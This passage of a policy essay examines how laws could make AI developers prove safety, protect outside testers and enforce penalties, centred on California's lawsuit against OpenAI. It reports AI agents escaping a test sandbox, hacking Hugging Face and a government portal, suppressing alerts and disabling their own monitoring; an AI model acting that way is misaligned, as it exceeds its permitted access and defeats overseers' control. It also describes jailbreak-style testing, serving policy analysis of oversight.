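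The duty also makes the research worth more to the company. Suppose each week of delay costs a developer $40 million, and it would need ten weeks of manual checks to show that a new agent isn't sabotaging the code it writes. A $200 million study that made those checks unnecessary would save $400 million on the first model alone. Without the duty, the developer would skip the checks and have no reason to pay for the study. Rivals could still copy the method, but a developer that waited for someone else to invent it would have to hold back its own model in the meantime.

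Bengio and colleagues give another reason to place the burden of proof on developers: governments may not build up the expertise to find every danger themselves. They would have regulators set the acceptable level of risk, hire experts to examine each case, and hold developers liable if their claims prove false.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

OpenAI has endorsed part of this idea. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those about aircraft or nuclear plants.

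卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The documentation covers the model's training, the barriers that contain it and the monitoring of what it does. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

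The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that a model also had to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

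The internal dissent is an excellent idea that a statute could copy. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and the company has been vague about who should impose such requirements. In September it proposed international safety standards but said they weren't meant as a system of licences or compulsory checks before release, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). It later proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that this proposal leaves open how it would be enforced and what role governments would play.

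The loss of a British military aircraft shows why an outsider should judge a safety case. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the danger that destroyed it.

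### Writing the duty into law

Drafters have to decide when the duty applies. OpenAI suggests basing its thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. For now, the computing thresholds in existing laws are more practical.

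US senators have discussed a weaker version of the duty. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that the commerce secretary might gain the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and to send auditors to test their products. Developers that must show proof only when asked can start training without it, so this version would give them less reason to do safety research early.

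Like a licence, a stricter duty could turn into a ban or a formality if nobody can make a convincing case for the most capable models. A statute could reduce both risks by introducing the duty in stages. At first, developers would have to write the case, answer an internal dissent and get an outside assessor's opinion before each large training run, but nobody could refuse permission. Developers would also have to list in each case what they couldn't show and which study might settle it, then report that study's findings in the next case. Later, a regulator would have to accept the case before a developer could train or release a model above a danger threshold.

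### How the law got medicines tested on children

The United States has used both a reward and an order to get companies to do research they had neglected. Until the late 1990s, drug companies had tested most medicines only on adults, so doctors often had to guess the right dose for a child. Under a 1997 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a company a written request for particular studies. If the company carries them out properly, it gets six more months without competition from cheaper copies, even if the drug turns out not to work in children.

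In 1998 the FDA also issued a rule ordering companies to study certain drugs in children. A federal court struck the rule down in 2002 because Congress hadn't given the agency that power. Congress granted it in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. The act requires studies in children for applications covering new active ingredients and new uses, among other things, unless the FDA waives or postpones the studies. The reward is still available too.

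The reward was popular with companies. *Pediatric Drug Research* (Government Accountability Office, 2007) found that companies agreed to 173 of the 214 requests to study patented drugs from 2002 to 2005. About 87% of the drugs that earned the extra months received important label changes. *Pediatric Research* (Government Accountability Office, 2011) found that companies had studied at least 130 products since late 2007, 80 under the legal requirement and 50 for the reward. The FDA's list of label changes under the two laws has since passed 1,000.

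The Treasury paid nothing directly for the reward, but buyers paid for it through six more months of high prices. The FDA estimated in 2001 that this would add $695 million a year to the country's spending on medicines, or about half of one per cent. The reward also depended on a drug's sales rather than on how much children needed the study. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) examined nine drugs and found that the typical company made a net gain of $134 million, with results ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of $508 million.

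The order is cheaper for buyers but slower than it looks, because the FDA can approve a drug for adults and let the company finish the children's studies later. *Completion Rate and Reporting of Mandatory Pediatric Postmarketing Studies* (Hwang, Orenstein and colleagues, 2019) followed 222 such studies of drugs approved between 2007 and 2014 and found that companies had completed only 34% of them by the end of 2017.

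The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A drug company has a legal monopoly that the state can extend, while an AI developer has only a few months' lead over its rivals. To give the developer six months without competition, the state would have to keep rival models off the market, including safer ones. The FDA can also enforce its demands because new drugs need its approval before they can be sold, and no American agency has that power over AI models. Researchers know how to find a child's dose, but not how to prove that a model isn't deceiving them. A five-year study is still useful for a drug that doctors will prescribe for thirty years, but not for a model that its developer replaces within a year.

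The written request is still worth copying. A technical agency could ask a developer a specific question, such as how often its monitoring misses sabotage by a model that knows how the monitoring works, and require it to publish the answer even if it is unfavourable. To avoid the FDA's backlog, the law could bar a developer from releasing its next frontier model until it has finished the overdue studies on the last one.

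### What deters outside testers

Outside researchers often find faults that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to look for. Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to poison someone when asked in Zulu. She needs to send it thousands of forbidden questions, which probably breaches the developer's terms of service.

An open letter of March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, complained that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often ruled out such research. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* explains that companies enforce these terms unevenly, often with no formal way to appeal. The student may fear losing her account more than being sued, because her other projects also depend on the account.

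| Barrier | What the tester risks | What a safe harbour would provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | A claim for breach of contract | No claims over good-faith research |
| Control of accounts | Suspension | No suspension for protected tests, and a quick appeal |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecution or a lawsuit for unauthorised access | A rule that protected tests count as authorised |
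| Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Liability for getting round a technical lock on software | An exemption for testing how a model behaves |

Outside researchers now face less risk from computer-misuse law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, so merely breaking a website's terms is probably not a crime. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But this policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it defines such research as work on security flaws, so testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm may not qualify.

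Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing technical locks, so that they could study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Office recommended against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the obstacles came mainly from developers' control over their own services rather than from copyright law, and suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act. It was largely right about the cause, since an exemption from copyright law would not restore a suspended account. A useful safe harbour has to cover all four barriers in the table.

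### What companies and governments offer

Companies can remove some of the barriers themselves. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws in their software, published a standard promise for its customers to adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that adopters agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to waive some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties sue them. The promise covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. If a bank adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another company's model, that company could still close the tester's account.

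The EU gives evaluators of frontier models the most access and protection. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model and require the developer to give them access, including to source code. The EU's Code of Practice also protects testers whom the Commission hasn't appointed. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate against them in court or by technical means. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Code's protections are the best existing text for a drafter to copy, though they bind only the companies that sign.

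Some governments have changed their criminal law to protect researchers, or proposed to. In December 2025 Portugal exempted good-faith security researchers from prosecution if they report what they find promptly, go no further than they need to and delete the data soon after the owner fixes the flaw. The exemption covers computer security flaws, so it wouldn't clearly protect the student with the Zulu questions. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved organisations test whether AI models could produce sexual images of children. Without that permission, a tester who got a model to produce such an image could be committing a crime.

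American legislators have been more willing to authorise selected evaluators than to protect volunteers. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators in their June 2025 report to California's governor, but SB 53, which the governor signed three months later, protects only employees. Illinois gives access to auditors whom developers hire. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Authorised evaluators see more than volunteers can, but they are less likely to try tests that nobody thought to commission.

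### Access to what the public can't see

A safe harbour lets researchers test publicly available models, but it doesn't give them computing power or access to unreleased models. Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and largely control the data and computing that outside audits depend on.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore require developers to give outside auditors deeper access from the start of a model's development. Auditors could retrain a copy of the model to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. They could also examine the model's internal calculations for signs that it has detected a test. A statute could give the same access to a few university teams each year, with an independent panel choosing them so that developers can't exclude their critics.

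### The security objection

Developers have reasonable worries about protecting outside researchers. A criminal caught extracting instructions for a cyberattack could claim to be a researcher, and anyone who reads a published method for defeating a model's safeguards can use it. Giving researchers deeper access also increases the number of people thieves could bribe.

Supporters of a safe harbour can reply that criminals already ignore the terms of service, so the rules mostly stop people who obey them. A safe harbour also needn't protect everyone who claims it. It could require testers to register a short plan beforehand or, for small tests, to keep dated notes showing what they were looking for. A fraudster with 400 stolen card numbers but no plan or notes would not qualify. The developer could still block the dangerous answers and fix the fault before the researcher publishes. Researchers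 with deeper access could work on the developer's own machines and take away only their results.

Tests of AI agents need a further limit, because an agent can harm people who never agreed to the experiment. A researcher testing whether an agent will break into a hospital's network should have to build an imitation network, and should lose protection if she uses a real one.

The objection is most convincing for biological and chemical weapons. A successful test there can produce dangerous instructions, and a 30-day delay doesn't make them harmless. The safe harbour should leave out those subjects unless the government has vetted the testers and they work in a secure facility. That would exclude some capable people, but it would still protect the student who asks in Zulu about poison, if the law defines weapons narrowly enough.

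## Enforcing the law

A company that cares only about profit obeys a rule if the penalty it can expect exceeds what it gains from breaking the rule:

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that the developer ends up paying, F is the penalty and G is the gain. Suppose a developer would gain $30 million by skipping a test and releasing a model two weeks early. It pays only if the authorities discover the breach, decide to sue and win the case. If the chances of these steps are 40%, 50% and 75%, p is 15%, and the penalty has to exceed $200 million to outweigh the gain.

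### Fines and revenue

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The developer in this example would expect to pay $150,000, and it would skip the test even if it were certain to pay the full $1 million.

OpenAI's annualized sales passed $40 billion in August 2026, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026). This figure is unaudited and scales up recent sales to a full year. The table shows how long a company with annual sales of $40 billion takes to bring in revenue equal to the maximum penalty under several laws.

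| Law | Largest penalty | Time to earn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | 2 seconds |
| Florida's law on deceptive trade practices | $10,000 per violation | 8 seconds |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | 3% of yearly turnover, here $1.2 billion | 11 days |

If a developer has a 15% chance of having to pay a $1.2 billion fine, the expected cost is $180 million, six times what the developer gains by skipping the test. But $1.2 billion is the maximum, and if the European Commission usually imposed a tenth of it, the expected cost would be $18 million, less than the developer gains. The maximum also depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it lags behind the current turnover of a fast-growing company.

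SB 53's maximum fine was $10 million until legislators cut it to meet objections to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Even $10 million is only about two hours of sales. The final text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has other weaknesses. It fines only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides a critical incident breaks the law but owes no penalty under it. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. The act also doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts 100 days is one violation or 100, so the maximum fine for it could be $1 million or $100 million.

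How a court counts violations can matter more than the size of each penalty. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the court counted each of roughly 240,000 misleading leaflets and other communications as a violation.

A company that breaks the law can also lose customers. If publicity about a breach reduced a developer's $40 billion in annual sales by 1%, the developer would lose $400 million a year, far more than any fine under SB 53. But few customers are likely to leave over a skipped test for biological weapons.

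### A framework with two readings

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developer or hiding what it can do. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If the group is right, OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

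OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only if a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that OpenAI's tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

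The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials accepted OpenAI's reading or never examined it.

The Midas Project has the better argument about timing, because a developer that can interpret its own rule on the day of a release can choose whichever reading the new model satisfies. In contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. A statute could treat safety frameworks the same way. If a reasonable reader would think a safeguard was compulsory, the developer would have to follow it until it published a change to the framework.

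OpenAI's good faith might not have protected it in court. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

Lawyers can compare two readings of a sentence, but they can't tell whether a model can work alone for a day. Even OpenAI has no definitive test of this kind of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. To contest OpenAI's judgement, an attorney general would need access to the model as it was in February and engineers who could run their own tests on it.

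### An attack outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

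California's SB 53 reportedly didn't require OpenAI to report any of this, though OpenAI disclosed it anyway. The attack matches much of the act's wording, since agents that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But three of the act's four definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody reported any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. It applies even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

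KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and says the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion concerns tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A regulator could therefore argue that the definition on deception applied, but it would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and an agent that escapes through a software flaw hasn't obviously deceived anyone.

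The requirement of actual harm was partly a late concession to opponents. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one of the changes made to satisfy them limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED that he still considers it strong and that he had needed a bill the governor would sign.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential ...", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that took over a hospital's server to run its own calculations and read no patient records. Replacing "and" with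 "or" would close that gap.

If the law counted every agent that ignored an instruction as a loss of control, officials could receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important cases. A workable rule would require a report whenever a model accessed a computer system outside the company without authorisation, whether or not it did damage. Officials might then hear about a small intrusion in time to prevent a larger one. California says that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, the month before the attack on Hugging Face. A report would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at the time, so the law should require monitoring as well as reporting.

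### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the case as the first a state has brought specifically over the cyberattacks. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on two older, general laws instead of SB 53. He could do so because a clause in SB 53 keeps a developer's duties under other laws in place, and other legislatures should copy that clause.

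One claim falls under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The other claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online than good to society, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

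California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money gained through unfair practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, Engadget reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state has not yet proved its case, and no court has ruled on either claim.

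The deception claim looks easier to prove, because a judge can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its records show, without deciding how safe a test has to be. But a company can avoid such claims by promising less. That wouldn't prevent a nuisance claim, which concerns the testing itself. The nuisance claim is also less certain, because the known intrusions affected a limited number of organisations and the harm to power grids and hospitals that the state fears hasn't happened. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to hold paint companies responsible for lead in homes, while in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment because it thought nuisance law didn't apply to the sale of a product.

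Criminal law is poorly suited to such an attack. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But that law generally applies only when someone accesses a computer intentionally. OpenAI told its models to hack in a test, but it says nobody directed them at Hugging Face.

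The maximum penalty could be tiny or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a court treated 80 of them as violations by both defendants, the maximum penalty would total $400,000, or about five minutes of sales. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians who read it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. OpenAI can't predict which approach a court would choose, so the threat of penalties does little to influence its decisions beforehand.

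### Getting the evidence

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI in October. His office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem is unknown (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho thinks the lawsuit could produce a fuller account because each side must hand over evidence before a trial (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A settlement could end that process early, so the state should agree to one only if OpenAI publishes the facts.

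A company has a reason to withhold evidence if the penalty for withholding it is small. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million fine, and its internal messages would raise its chance of losing from 10% to 60%. Withholding them saves it $50 million on average. The EU's AI Act deals with this well. The European Commission can send a provider a formal request for information or documents. If the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for breaking its main duties.

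Evidence can also disappear. In August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack and of earlier incidents, and to protect staff who reported wrongdoing. Their letter cites press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. California's complaint adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent disables its own monitoring, investigators may have no record of what it did.

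A statute could therefore require developers to record their agents' actions on a separate system that the agents can't alter, and to keep the records for five years. If records of an incident were missing, a court could presume that they would have counted against the developer, much as European courts can when a company refuses to hand over evidence in a product-liability case.

### Expertise

In September 2025, after deaths that families linked to ChatGPT, Bonta said of making the chatbot safer, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about 'serious concerns' with ChatGPT's safety*, The San Francisco Standard, 2025). Focusing on the outcome was reasonable for an office with little technical knowledge. The 2026 lawsuit requires more detail, because a judge who orders OpenAI to monitor its agents has to specify what counts as monitoring.

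An order to use "adequate safeguards" would start another argument about what "adequate" means. A better order might require every hacking test to stop automatically within a minute if an agent contacts an unapproved address, and require an outsider to try to defeat that mechanism every three months. The state needs people who understand how developers run these tests to write such an order. Twenty engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, the equivalent of ten maximum fines under SB 53. A court can also appoint a neutral expert at the parties' expense. This is a cheaper way to supervise one company, but it doesn't help officials decide whom to investigate.

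### Other enforcers

Florida brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users and includes claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November at least eight states had sued over the chatbot. Their complaints make unproven allegations that it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, and has coached people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it.

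Having several enforcers makes it more likely that a company is penalised for a breach. If each of eight states had an independent 15% chance of catching and defeating the company, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 73%. The true figure would be lower, because real cases rest on much of the same evidence and similar laws, but it would still be much higher than with only one attorney general. The disadvantage is that eight courts could issue eight different orders about the same model.

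OpenAI's objection to being singled out is no defence if it broke the law, but it raises a policy problem. A developer that must slow its testing while its rivals carry on falls behind, whichever is more careful. Four advocacy groups have sued five developers together, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They are seeking court orders, not money. But since 2004, private claimants under this law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for groups that no AI agent attacked.

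The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can investigate the whole industry and is doing so. Detrow and Myrow describe its inquiry as following the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such inquiries can take years, and delay weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine paid after four years has to be about 46% larger to deter as much as an immediate one, so the $200 million penalty in the opening example would have to be about $293 million.

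### Remedies beyond fines

An order to stop can cost a developer far more than a fine. If each week of delay costs $40 million, a four-week halt costs $160 million, or 160 times the largest single penalty under SB 53. The 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests until it showed it could run them safely. But a developer that stops those tests also stops learning how dangerous its models are, so such an order should also forbid it to release any model it hasn't been able to test.

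Making a company surrender its profits removes the reason to break the law only if the authorities catch every breach. The developer in the opening example gains $30 million and has a 15% chance of having to give it back, so on average it keeps $25.5 million. To deter it, the state would need an additional penalty of more than $170 million, only slightly less than the $200 million needed without taking the profits. It is also hard to work out how much of a developer's profit came from unsafe testing.

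Florida's complaint also seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for what the Florida Attorney General calls reckless and wilful conduct. Shareholders ultimately bear a fine on the company, whereas personal liability gives managers their own reason to delay a release. It can also make them avoid learning about problems, so a statute should attach it to a specific duty, such as truthfully certifying before each release that the company has completed the tests in its framework.

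Orders can also make later fines effective. The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can if the company breaks an earlier order. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises and paid no fine. In 2019 the Commission announced a $5 billion penalty for violating that order, about 9% of the company's revenue the previous year. A similar order against an AI developer could require specific monitoring and set a penalty for each day without it. The company would then know the penalty for a breach in advance, and officials would no longer have to prove that its testing was unreasonable.
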